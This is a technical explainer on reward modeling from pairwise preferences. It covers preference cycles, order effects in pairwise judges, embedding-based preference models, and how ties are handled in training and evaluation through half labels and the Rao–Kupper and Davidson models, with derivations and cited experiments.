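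So the cycles seem real, but the best scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and about 0.0013 after a correction for noise, compared with the one bit in a coin flip. These scores are for whole language models, averaged over many prompts and voters, and such averaging can itself create cycles. We can therefore infer little from this result about how often cycles occur among the completions of one prompt.

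### Order effects in joint pair models

A joint pair model can represent a cycle, but its probability for A over B can change when B comes first. Most language models process text from left to right, so their representation of the second completion depends on the first, but not vice versa.

Nie and colleagues place the better response at random in the first or second position during training, so that position alone doesn't predict the label. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) describes a stronger version that draws a new random order for each example in every pass through the data. With random order, a model gains nothing by always favoring one position, but its predictions for the two orders can still disagree. Zhang and colleagues write that the output remains highly asymmetric even after shuffling.

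The order of the responses can change a pairwise judge's accuracy by a large amount. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several judges with the responses in original and reversed order. On a test of instruction following, one judge, RRM-7B, scored 75.8 in one order and 29.6 in the other. These scores add up to 105.4, close to the total of 100 that a judge would get if its choices were based only on position.

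Averaging both orders solves the problem for pairs:

$$P(A \succ B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(g(x, A, B)) + 1 - \sigma(g(x, B, A))\big].$$

If the model gives A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.45 when A comes second, the average is 0.625, and B gets exactly 0.375. This averaging requires a second pass. For longer lists, averaging over every order quickly becomes impractical, since four completions have 24 orders. Rotating the list instead, so that each completion takes each position once, needs only four passes.

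Averaging probabilities can identify a preferred response where averaging final verdicts gives a tie. In the example, the two verdicts contradict each other, but the probabilities still favor A. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*) measured the difference using language models prompted to act as judges, without further training. On RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better response, combining the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 56.7% to 73.1%.

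Their results also suggest that reading two responses together mainly helps strong models. GPT-4o did better when it compared two responses (90.5%) than when it graded them separately (88.0%). The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate grades (79.3%) than in its best pairwise setting (76.8%). This fits the modest gain that Nie and colleagues found with a 70-billion-parameter model, although small models could also benefit from reading responses together if they were trained to do it.

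### An embedding in place of the score

The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues reads each completion separately, like a scorer, but can represent cycles. It replaces the score with an embedding, a short vector of numbers. In the simplest version, completion $i$ gets two numbers, $(a_i, b_i)$, and the log odds that the judge prefers $i$ to $j$ are

$$g(i, j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ changes the formula's sign, so a probability of $p$ becomes $1 - p$ and the order of the completions can't affect the prediction. If $b$ is 1 for every completion, the formula becomes $a_i - a_j$, the score difference in the Bradley–Terry model with $a$ as the score.

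Cycles appear when the vectors point in different directions. For unit vectors at angles $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, the formula equals $\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$. If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the log odds for A over B, B over C and C over A are all sin 120°, or 0.866, which gives a probability of 0.704 for each. Multiplying the log odds by 0.8 gives log 2 and reproduces the two-thirds majorities of the three judges. The actual model computes such a scaling factor from the prompt.

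With longer embeddings, the log odds are a sum of several of these two-number terms. Zhang and colleagues prove that $2K$ numbers per completion are enough to represent any table of log odds among $K$ completions, provided that swapping two completions flips the sign of their log odds. Comparing all the pairs still takes only $K$ passes, since the pairwise step is simple arithmetic on short vectors.

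Zhang and colleagues first tested the General Preference Model on artificial cycles made from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates completions on several criteria. For example, completion A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on honesty. On four such datasets, the model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while a Bradley–Terry scorer got between 50.0% and 62.9%. A scorer that gives each completion a single score can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, or 66.7%, so the best of these results are near the limit. The experiment confirms that the model can learn cycles, but it doesn't show that modeling ordinary preference data requires this ability, because they selected the data for cycles and tested on the training prompts with different pairs.

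On RewardBench, the best version with a 2-billion-parameter base model averaged 82.3%, against 74.9% for the scorer. With an 8-billion-parameter base, the gap was smaller (91.9% against 90.6%), and the scorer did slightly better on safety and reasoning. The ability to represent cycles can't directly explain these gains, because each comparison in the test has only one better and one worse response, so a scorer could in principle get every pair right. The longer embedding may make learning easier, especially for a small model.

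Zhang and colleagues then used each predictor to train a language model and compared its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. With their own training method and the 2-billion-parameter predictors, the language model won 48.3% of comparisons after three rounds of training with the General Preference Model and 44.2% with the scorer. Training with the General Preference Model produced longer answers, averaging 2,582 tokens against 2,151. Corrected for length, the win rates were 37.7% with the General Preference Model and 42.2% with the scorer. The scorer had the higher corrected win rate in all four third-round comparisons, so the evidence that the General Preference Model improves training is weak.

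### One number per completion in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually needs a single reward for each completion, which a scorer provides directly. Nie and colleagues first used an online version of DPO, which learns from a preferred and a rejected completion. They later switched to a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several completions for a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. In a test with users, GRPO raised engagement breadth by 1.52% over online DPO. Nie and colleagues think this is likely because GRPO uses the scores of all the completions.

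Subtracting the group's average also removes the arbitrary constant that training on pairs leaves in each prompt's scores. This constant caused a problem in CharacterFlywheel when Nie and colleagues looked for difficult prompts by choosing those with the lowest average scores. Longer conversations received lower scores regardless of quality, so they got four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. They now choose prompts whose completions have widely spread scores, and the spread doesn't change when all the scores shift together. However, another part of their process keeps the best of several completions only if its score passes a fixed threshold, so whether it is kept still depends on the constant.

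To fit into this kind of training, pairwise predictors must also produce a single number for each completion. Zhang and colleagues average a completion's log odds of beating the other samples for the same prompt. For the three completions at 0°, 120° and 240°, all the averages are zero, so the language model learns nothing from the cycle, just as it would from three equal scores. Other methods keep the pairwise preferences and look for a mixture of completions that no rival beats more than half the time. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that approaches to cycles based on pairwise classification and randomized sorting effectively abandon reward modeling.

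### What scores recover when the Bradley–Terry model is false

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that even when no scores can match the true probabilities, minimizing the pairwise logistic loss gives the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to them. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, the extra log loss from predicting the wrong probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. They also identify a case in which scores are exact. If a developer draws every winner from one source and every loser independently from another, the correct score for a completion is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winners' source to its probability under the losers' source.

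With unlimited data and a model that can give each completion any score, the scores rank completions by their average probability of beating a randomly drawn competitor, according to a theorem in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). This is the Borda rule, an 18th-century voting method.

At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to every score is zero, which means that each completion's average predicted probability of winning equals its true average. The predicted average always rises with the score, so a completion with a higher score must have a higher true average, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds.

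The ranking by fitted scores can differ from the results of direct comparisons. In an example based on one of Xing's, judges prefer completion X to Y with probability 0.599, X to Z with probability 0.599, and Y to Z with probability 0.881. X wins both of its comparisons, but its average win probability is 0.599, while Y's is 0.641 because judges prefer Y to Z so often. If all three pairs appear equally often, the fitted scores are 0.98 for X, 1.11 for Y and 0 for Z. A developer who kept the highest-scoring completion would choose Y, even though most judges prefer X to Y.

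The ranking also depends on which competitors are in the data. Suppose the language model produces a paraphrase of X that judges consider exactly as good. X's average falls to 0.566, but Y's falls further, to 0.561, because Y now has two opponents that usually beat it. X moves into first place even though no judge's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer.

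Whether Y's first place is a mistake depends on why the judges' preferences have this pattern. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favors answers that are broadly acceptable over answers that divide people, which some developers may want. Xing considers the possibility that X is much better than Y in a way that is hard to notice, such as avoiding a subtle error. A vote close to 50–50 can mean that two completions are about equally good or that the judges missed the difference, and Xing proves that comparison data alone can't separate these explanations. A joint pair model or an embedding could therefore predict the 0.599 exactly without showing which explanation is right.

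## WebGPT: a tie as half a win for each side

When two completions are about equally good, a labeler can mark the pair as a tie. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) trained a reward model at OpenAI on comparisons that included ties, with a target of 0.5 for each side of a tied pair.

### The comparisons and the reward model

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that searches the web, collects quotations and writes a paragraph-length answer with references. Almost all of its questions came from ELI5, a dataset taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Labelers read two answers to the same question and chose one of five ratings: A much better, A better, equally good, B better or B much better. For training, Nakano and colleagues merged "much better" with "better", which left three labels.

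WebGPT used about 16,000 of its 21,548 comparisons to train the final reward models and kept the rest for evaluation. The public dataset contains the 19,578 comparisons considered suitable for reward modeling. Each answer in it has a score between −1 and 1, and both answers in a tie score 0. The paper doesn't give the share of ties, but readers can calculate it for the public dataset by counting the comparisons scored 0.

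The reward model is a pointwise scorer that takes a question and one answer with its references and outputs a single score. Nakano and colleagues started from a GPT-3 model that they had already trained on demonstrations of people browsing the web, replaced its token logits with this score, and trained it under the Bradley–Terry assumption.

WebGPT used the scores mainly to choose among samples. Its largest version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Labelers preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, with each tie counted as half a win.

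### The loss for a tied pair

The pairwise logistic loss can take any target between 0 and 1, in the same form as the loss of CharacterFlywheel's joint pair model. With $d$ for the margin, a target of 0.5 gives the average of the losses for the two possible winners:

$$L_{\text{tie}}(d) = \tfrac{1}{2} \log(1 + e^{-d}) + \tfrac{1}{2} \log(1 + e^{d}).$$

To simplify this, write $1 + e^{-d}$ as $e^{-d/2}(e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2})$ and $1 + e^{d}$ as $e^{d/2}(e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2})$. The logarithms of the outer factors are $-d/2$ and $d/2$, which cancel in the average. This leaves

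$$L_{\text{tie}}(d) = \log\left(e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2}\right) = \log\left(2 \cosh \tfrac{d}{2}\right).$$

The hyperbolic cosine has its lowest value, 1, at zero. So the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, and its value there is log 2, or 0.693. Its gradient with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{dL_{\text{tie}}}{dd} = \tfrac{1}{2} \tanh \tfrac{d}{2} = \sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

| Margin | Loss if the first wins | Loss if the second wins | Loss for a tie | Gradient for a tie |
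|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.974 | 0.724 | 0.122 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.813 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 1.127 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 2.018 | 0.482 |

If answers A and B about the blue sky have scores of 2.0 and 1.0 and the judge calls them equal, the loss is 0.813. Training then lowers A's score and raises B's with a strength of 0.231, about a third of the strength if the judge had picked B.

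For small margins, the loss rises above log 2 by about $d^2/8$, so a half label acts much like a squared-error penalty on the margin. For large margins, the loss grows in proportion to the margin, and the gradient never exceeds 0.5 in magnitude. If a pair with an obvious winner is mistakenly labeled a tie, the label therefore produces a gradient at most half as large as a label naming the wrong winner would.

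When several judges label the same pair, the best margin, meaning the one that minimizes the loss, depends on the share of wins plus half the share of ties. If five of ten judges prefer A, three call it a tie and two prefer B, the average target is 0.65 and the best margin is 0.619. Without the ties, A wins five of seven comparisons, or 0.714, and the best margin is 0.916.

Counting a tie as half a win changes the meaning of the predicted probability. Nakano and colleagues describe a score difference of 1 as a preference of about 73%. Because they trained with ties labeled 0.5, this is the expected share of wins plus half the expected share of ties. It could mean 73% wins and 27% losses, or 58% wins, 30% ties and 12% losses.

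### How a ranking loss can drop ties

Ranking losses for search usually sum over the pairs in which one item has a higher label than the other:

$$L = \sum_{i,j:\; y_i > y_j} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right).$$

If a judge rates the four answers about the sky 4, 4, 2 and 1, this sum has five terms instead of six, because A and B have equal ratings and $y_i > y_j$ fails in both directions. The code runs without an error, so a developer may not notice that the tie is missing. The loss doesn't require leaving out ties. Burges and colleagues had already written RankNet's loss for any target probability, including 0.5 for two documents that should have the same rank.

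Dropping ties can change the order of the completions as well as the margins. Suppose ten judges compare completion E with A, and one prefers E while nine call it a tie. Of ten others who compare F with A, seven prefer F and three prefer A. Counting each tie as half a win gives E a share of 0.55 against A and F a share of 0.70, so the fitted scores put E 0.20 above A and F 0.85 above A. Without the ties, E's only remaining comparison is a win, so the loss keeps falling as E's score rises, and E ends up far above F because of one vote.

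Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so this exact case is rare, but the same kind of distortion can occur across many similar pairs. For example, labelers might usually call two answers equal when they differ only in length, but choose the longer one in the few cases where they have a preference. A model trained without the ties would learn only from those few cases and might give length too much weight.

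The argument for dropping ties is that some contain little information. A labeler may choose "equally good" because the task is hard or the answers are long, and a label of 0.5 then pulls the two scores together even if one answer is better. But a tie affects training only when the model scores the answers differently, because the gradient is zero when the scores are equal.

Some training software accepts only a winner and a loser. A developer can still include a tie by entering it twice, once with each winner. The total loss is then

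$$\log(1 + e^{-d}) + \log(1 + e^{d}) = 2 L_{\text{tie}}(d),$$

which is the half-label loss with twice the weight. In the example with ten judges, duplicating the three ties gives A eight wins out of 13, or 0.615, instead of 0.65. Giving each copy a weight of 0.5 corrects this. In the earlier code for the margin matrix, entering 0.5 in both directions makes a tie count as one labeled pair, while entering 1 in both directions makes it count as two.

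A developer could also pick the winner of each tie at random. The loss is the same on average as with half labels, but the random picks add noise. If the developer picks each winner only once, before training, a large model may memorize these arbitrary choices.

### What a half label leaves out

A model trained with half labels can't predict how often judges will call a pair a tie. Its probabilities for A over B and B over A always add to 1, which leaves no probability for a tie. If two completions are identical, a judge should call them equal every time, but the model predicts that each wins half the time. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models give ties their own probability.

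With half labels, unanimous ties also have the same effect on training as an even split between the two completions. If ten judges all mark a tie, the total loss is $10 \log(2\cosh(d/2))$. If five prefer A and five prefer B, it is $5\log(1+e^{-d}) + 5\log(1+e^{d})$, which is the same function.

If all ten judges find two answers equal, a developer can use either. If five strongly prefer a short answer and five a detailed one, the best choice depends on the user. The fitted scores lose this distinction, which is present in the original labels.

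Developers can deal with some of this before training. In *From Correctness to Utility*, Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) trained a model called PUM to score the opening of a solution to a math problem. To label each opening, they had six small language models try the problem with and without it, and gave it a higher value the more it raised their success rates. Each model made eight attempts, so one extra success changes its success rate by 0.125, and small differences may be due to chance.

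Zhou and colleagues require a minimum difference before they name a winner, and they can label closer pairs as ties. They discard pairs when the small models disagree about which item is better, so that the loss doesn't treat these pairs the same as pairs that are about equal. They then train with the pairwise logistic loss on targets of 1, 0.5 and 0.

### Tests of keeping and dropping ties

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, directly compared using half labels with dropping ties, although not on text. They trained world models, which predict how a game changes after each move. For each pair of predicted changes, a program labeled the one closer to the true change as preferred, or labeled the pair a tie if both were equally far from it. Each change's score was the log probability that the world model assigned to it.

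They tested two ways of choosing which situations to compare: at random, or with a focus on those where the model was uncertain, which is the RENEW method. Each run used 10,000 labels. The table shows the average prediction error over five runs with its 95% confidence interval, and lower is better:

| Game | Choice of situations | Ties dropped | Ties at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Random | 0.023 ± 0.002 | 0.021 ± 0.001 |
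| Maze | RENEW | 0.022 ± 0.002 | 0.022 ± 0.001 |
| Sliding tiles | Random | 1.26 ± 0.03 | 1.27 ± 0.02 |
| Sliding tiles | RENEW | 1.32 ± 0.07 | 1.27 ± 0.07 |
| Sokoban | Random | 0.115 ± 0.025 | 0.086 ± 0.018 |
| Sokoban | RENEW | 0.078 ± 0.020 | 0.085 ± 0.025 |

Counting a tie as half a win for each side gave the lower error in three rows, and dropping ties did in two. The largest difference, a 25% lower error on Sokoban with random choice, did not appear with RENEW's choice. Bhamidipaty and colleagues conclude that their method isn't sensitive to how it handles ties, and drop ties by default.

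This result may be weak evidence about text. Some of the ties were probably between identical predictions, because the same model made both for the same situation and move. Identical predictions always have the same score, so a half label on them has no effect on training. Two tied answers to a question are almost never identical, so their half label does affect the scores. The program's labels also had no noise, whereas people may mark a tie because they are unsure or in a hurry.

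*EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested duplicated ties on image editing. Annotators rated each edited image from 1 to 4 on how well it followed the instruction and on its visual quality. Two images can tie overall because one followed the instruction better and the other looked better. Wu and colleagues entered such a pair twice, with a different winner each time. They argue that this teaches the model about the trade-off between instruction following and visual quality.

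However, the ranking loss uses only a combined score for each image, and neither copy records the quality on which its winner was better. Mathematically, the two copies are the same as one comparison with a label of 0.5 and double weight. EditReward predicts a mean and an uncertainty for each score, so it can bring the preference probability closer to 0.5 either by moving the means together or by increasing the uncertainty.

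Wu and colleagues report a smoother training loss and more consistent validation gains with the duplicated ties. The version with duplicated ties scored higher on GenAI-Bench (63.97 against 62.24), AURORA-Bench (53.33 against 51.36) and ImagenHub (36.18 against 32.45), but lower on their own benchmark (36.78 against 37.81). It also had 200,000 training pairs instead of 130,000, so the differences in score could come from the ties, the extra data or both.

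PUM offers only indirect evidence. When it guided a search over partial solutions with a budget of 100, a small Qwen model solved 78.0% of the competition problems in MATH500, compared with 74.6% for the best alternative. The alternatives differ from PUM in what they learn to predict, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the half labels either.

The closest evidence on text is about weak preferences. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained language models to critique a response and then score it. In their data, each preference had a strength from 0 to 3. Removing the pairs with a strength of 0 or 1 raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 70.7% to 72.9%. They suggest that weak preferences add noise. The experiment compared removing these pairs only with training on them as ordinary wins, so it doesn't show whether half labels would have been better than removal.

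In WebGPT, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, and a tie were as informative as a preference, this trend implies that dropping the ties would lower accuracy by roughly 0.6 points. A tie is probably less informative about which answer is better, so the actual drop may be smaller. A drop of 0.6 points would be hard to detect with a few thousand test pairs.

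Nakano and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would train the same reward model on the released WebGPT comparisons with the ties dropped, kept at 0.5 or duplicated. The test should measure log loss as well as accuracy, because half labels change the margins even where they leave the order unchanged. Until someone runs it, half labels seem like a reasonable default for text, since they use all the data and need no extra computation. Dropping ties makes more sense if labelers often used them to skip hard cases.

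### Ties in evaluation

Ties in the test labels also need a rule, because neither order of the two scores is correct. The simplest choices are to leave these pairs out or to give each one half credit. Suppose 20% of the labels are ties and a predictor gets 70% of the other pairs right. Its accuracy is 70% without the ties and 66% with half credit, so two papers can report different accuracies for the same predictor.

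Counting a tie as half a win works well for comparing language models, where the aim is to estimate a win rate. WebGPT's 56% win rate against its human demonstrators could mean 46% wins, 20% ties and 34% losses, so it may have won fewer than half the comparisons outright. Nakano and colleagues counted ties as half a win in both training and evaluation, so the reward model's probabilities and the human win rates measure the same thing. A second reward model, trained on separate data, predicted the human win rates well when WebGPT chose the best of up to 64 answers.

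A developer can test whether a scorer recognizes ties by predicting a tie whenever the margin is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the scores for the four answers about the sky give one tie, between B and C, whose margin is 0.5. This is the same as predicting a tie when the preference probability is between 0.354 and 0.646. The developer has to choose the threshold on separate validation data and choose it again for each model, because doubling all the scores would double the margins and remove the tie.

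Log loss needs no threshold, since a tied label can keep the 0.5 target used in training. But each tie adds at least 0.693 to the total loss, even if the model predicts exactly 0.5. If 20% of the labels are ties, the average log loss can't fall below 0.139, so log losses from datasets with different shares of ties aren't directly comparable.

The predictor can also produce ties. A scalar head almost never gives two different texts the same score, but a language model that writes a grade often does. IRPM's model, which writes a score between 0.0 and 10.0, gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of test pairs when it used a 32-billion-parameter base model. Song and colleagues give these pairs half credit, which is the accuracy expected from breaking ties at random. Counting them as errors would lower the reported accuracy by about 4 points.

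Averaging several sampled scores removes most of these ties. The tie rate fell to 2.3% with two samples and 0.47% with eight. One reason is that averages can take more values. A judge that gives whole numbers from 0 to 10 has 11 possible scores, while the average of eight such scores can take 81 values.

Ties explain only part of the improvement from averaging, though Song and colleagues call the high tie rate a key factor. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, averaging eight scores raised accuracy from 79.6% to 84.8%. With a single score, 5.1% of the pairs were ties, and each already received half credit. Ordering them all correctly would have raised accuracy by only about 2.5 points, so the rest of the gain must come from pairs that a single score put in the wrong order.

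Half credit for ties extends to longer lists. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of research ideas that includes groups of four with a known order. If a judge gives its top score to $k$ ideas, including the best one, it gets $1/k$ of a point. The benchmark also checks all six pairs in each group and gives half a point for each pair with equal scores. A judge that gives the four ideas, from best to worst, scores of 8, 8, 7 and 5 gets 0.5 for its top choice and 5.5 out of 6, or 0.917, for the pairs.

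Under these rules, a judge that gives every idea the same score gets 25% for the top choice and 50% for the pairs, the same as random guessing. This makes it fairer to compare written grades with a reward model's scores, which almost never tie. Frequent ties still move a judge's accuracy toward 50%. On pairs based on peer reviews, the best existing judge that Xin and colleagues tested was 62.8% accurate, compared with 67.8% for their own reward model. If that judge had tied on 10% of the pairs, it would have been 64.2% accurate on the rest.

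## Rao–Kupper and Davidson: a tie as a third outcome

A scorer trained with half labels can learn from ties but cannot predict them. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper (1967) and Roger Davidson (1970) addressed this problem by extending the Bradley–Terry model in different ways. Both versions give a win, a tie and a loss each a probability, using one parameter in addition to the scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain both derivations in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* and use the models to train language models.

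### Rao–Kupper: a threshold of perception

Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge's perception may not be sharp enough to detect a small difference. Suppose the judge perceives the margin $d$ plus a random error, and names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α in either direction. If the error follows a logistic distribution, the two win probabilities are

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-d - \alpha).$$

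The remaining probability goes to a tie, written $A \sim B$. With $\theta = e^{\alpha}$, the win probabilities become $e^d/(e^d + \theta)$ and $1/(1 + \theta e^d)$. Subtracting both from 1 gives

$$P(A \sim B) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\,e^d}{(e^d + \theta)(1 + \theta e^d)} = (\theta^2 - 1)\,P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ A).$$

When the threshold is zero, θ is 1, ties have zero probability, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two equally good completions tie with probability $(\theta - 1)/(\theta + 1)$. This probability is one third when θ is 2, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.693.

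### Davidson: the geometric mean of the two win probabilities

Davidson started from two requirements. The odds of a win to a loss should stay at $e^d$, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

$$P(A \sim B) = \nu \sqrt{P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ A)}.$$

Write $p$ for the probability that A wins. The first requirement makes the probability of a loss $p e^{-d}$, and the second makes the probability of a tie $\nu p e^{-d/2}$. The three must add up to 1, so

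$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d} + \nu e^{-d/2}}.$$

This is a softmax over three options, in which the score of the tie is the average of the two completions' scores plus log ν. Two equal completions tie with probability $\nu/(2 + \nu)$, which is one in three when ν is 1. (Chen and colleagues define the parameter as half of the ν used here.)

### The two models compared

With θ = 2 and ν = 1, the models agree at a margin of zero and then separate:

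| Margin | Model | Win | Tie | Loss | Odds of win to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 2 | Rao–Kupper | 0.787 | 0.150 | 0.063 | 12.4 |
| 2 | Davidson | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 7.4 |
| 4 | Rao–Kupper | 0.965 | 0.026 | 0.009 | 106 |
| 4 | Davidson | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 54.6 |

As the margin grows, ties become rare faster under Rao–Kupper than under Davidson, because Rao–Kupper makes the probability of a tie proportional to the product of the two win probabilities, and Davidson makes it proportional to the square root of that product. Of the two models, only Davidson keeps the odds of a win to a loss at $e^2$, or about 7.4, at a margin of 2.

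This property comes from the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which says that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. Under the axiom, adding a tie button to a website takes the same fraction of votes from A as from B, so the decisive votes still follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same scores. A developer could drop the ties, or combine votes from a site that has a tie button with votes from one that doesn't, and still estimate the right margins. Under Rao–Kupper, dropping the ties would inflate a margin of 2 to log 12.4, or 2.52.

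Half labels shrink the learned margin under both models. At a true margin of 2, the share of wins plus half the share of ties is 0.862 under Rao–Kupper and 0.788 under Davidson. A Bradley–Terry scorer trained on half labels would learn a margin of 1.83 under Rao–Kupper and 1.31 under Davidson.

A developer can't tell from a single pair which model is right. Suppose five of ten judges prefer A, three call it a tie and two prefer B. Both models fit these votes exactly. Rao–Kupper does so with θ = 2 and a margin of 0.693, and Davidson with ν = 0.949 and a margin of 0.916, which is the same margin as when the ties are dropped. To choose between the models, the developer needs votes on enough pairs to see how quickly ties become rare as the margin grows.

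### Davidson's model as two decisions

Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, show that Davidson's model is equivalent to two decisions in a row. The judge first decides whether to name a winner at all, with probability

$$P(\text{decisive}) = \frac{2\cosh(d/2)}{2\cosh(d/2) + \nu},$$

and then picks A with the Bradley–Terry probability σ(*d*). At a margin of 2 with ν = 1, the judge names a winner with probability 0.755 and then picks A with probability 0.881, and the product is the 0.665 in the table. Rao–Kupper doesn't split this way, because its threshold affects both whether the judge chooses and which side wins.

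Davidson's loss for a decisive pair is the pairwise logistic loss plus a term for predicting that the judge would pick a winner. That second term depends only on the size of the margin, so a tie gives information about how far apart two completions are but not about which is better. Ties can still affect the order indirectly when completions share opponents.

Arnaudo and colleagues use a variant of this model for a different task. A language model compares two texts, such as cover letters, and names the features on which they differ. Not mentioning a feature counts as the third outcome. The variant also allows for a judge that favors the first text shown. In an older extension of Davidson's model, this preference also changes the tie rate, so a tie is most likely when the first text is slightly worse. In Arnaudo and colleagues' version, position affects only which text is chosen when there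 is no tie.

### Losses and gradients

The loss is the negative log probability of the observed outcome. For Rao–Kupper, the losses for a win by A and for a tie are

$$L_{\text{win}} = \log(1 + \theta e^{-d}), \qquad L_{\text{tie}} = \log(1 + \theta e^{-d}) + \log(1 + \theta e^{d}) - \log(\theta^2 - 1).$$

For Davidson, they are

$$L_{\text{win}} = \log(1 + e^{-d} + \nu e^{-d/2}), \qquad L_{\text{tie}} = \log(e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu) - \log \nu.$$

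The gradients with respect to the margin are simple expressions in the predicted probabilities:

| Label | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | −[P(tie) + P(loss)] | −[½P(tie) + P(loss)] |
| Tie | P(win) − P(loss) | ½[P(win) − P(loss)] |

At a margin of 2, the losses are as follows, with the gradients in parentheses. A negative gradient means that training increases the margin.

| Label | Bradley–Terry with half labels | Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | Davidson, ν = 1 |
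|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 0.127 (−0.119) | 0.240 (−0.213) | 0.408 (−0.212) |
| Tie | 1.127 (0.381) | 1.900 (0.724) | 1.408 (0.288) |
| B wins | 2.127 (0.881) | 2.759 (0.937) | 2.408 (0.788) |

For large margins, a tie therefore pulls the scores together about twice as hard under Rao–Kupper as under Davidson or half labels, with a gradient that approaches 1 instead of 0.5. This could be a disadvantage if some judges mark ties carelessly.

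Davidson's gradient for a tie is exactly the average of its gradients for a win by A and a win by B. With ν fixed, unanimous ties and an even split of wins therefore lead to the same scores, as they do with half labels. The model can distinguish the two cases only if ν depends on the texts, the prompt or the judge.

### Setting the tie parameter

The simplest method is to decide how often two equal completions should tie. For a tie rate of $t$ between equal completions, the parameters are

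$$\theta = \frac{1 + t}{1 - t}, \qquad \nu = \frac{2t}{1 - t}.$$

The rate $t$ is higher than the share of ties in a dataset, because most datasets include many pairs with a clear winner. Chen and colleagues assume that equal completions tie half the time, which gives θ = 3 and ν = 2.

*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is a version of DPO that uses Rao–Kupper probabilities. Guo and colleagues chose the threshold to keep the initial loss at or below 1.0 for decisive pairs and 1.5 for ties. Margins are near zero at the start of DPO, and if they are exactly zero, only thresholds between 0.45 and 0.54 meet both limits. The main experiments used 0.5, which gives a tie probability of 0.245 when the margin is zero. Results changed little for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. Training diverged on one of four datasets at 0.8 and on three at 1.2.

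The effect of a threshold depends on the scale of the scores, which in DPO is set by the constant β. In TODO's main experiments β was 0.01, so a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a difference of 50 between the two log ratios. Chen and colleagues use a larger threshold, log 3 or about 1.10, but with β at 0.1 it corresponds to a difference of only 11. A threshold that works in one setup may be a poor choice in another.

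A developer can also learn the parameter along with the scores. Arnaudo and colleagues note that the log-likelihoods of both models are concave in their usual parameters, so when ranking fixed items, any local optimum is also a global one. That guarantee does not hold when a neural network computes the scores, and the same is true of the Bradley–Terry model.

### The 2024 experiments with language models

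The first tests on language models used small models, such as Pythia-2.8B, that are far weaker than current ones. The scores are out of date, but the test designs still show what tied pairs can and can't contribute.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, asked what a Bradley–Terry scorer learns if judges really follow Rao–Kupper but have no tie option. They assume that a judge who would have declared a tie picks a side at random. The fitted margin $\hat d$ is then smaller than the true one:

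$$\hat d = d + \log \frac{2\theta + (1 + \theta^2)e^{-d}}{1 + \theta^2 + 2\theta e^{-d}} \qquad (d > 0).$$

For θ = 2, this turns a margin of 2 into 1.83, the same shrinkage as with half labels. The shrinkage never exceeds $\log[(1 + \theta^2)/(2\theta)]$, which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5.

The result assumes random picks. A judge without a tie button might instead go with the faint difference they perceive. The threshold would then have no effect, the win probability would be σ(*d*), and the Bradley–Terry model would be exactly right. Real judges probably do some of each.

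Anthropic's public preference data don't include tie labels, so for their main experiment Liu, Ge and Zhu asked two language models whether the responses in each pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 70B labeled 847 as ties and Qwen2 72B labeled 3,553. The researchers then trained Pythia-2.8B on subsets with different shares of ties, once with the Rao–Kupper loss and once with ordinary DPO, which used the original winner of each tied pair. One of the two large models labeled the ties and the other judged the trained models' answers.

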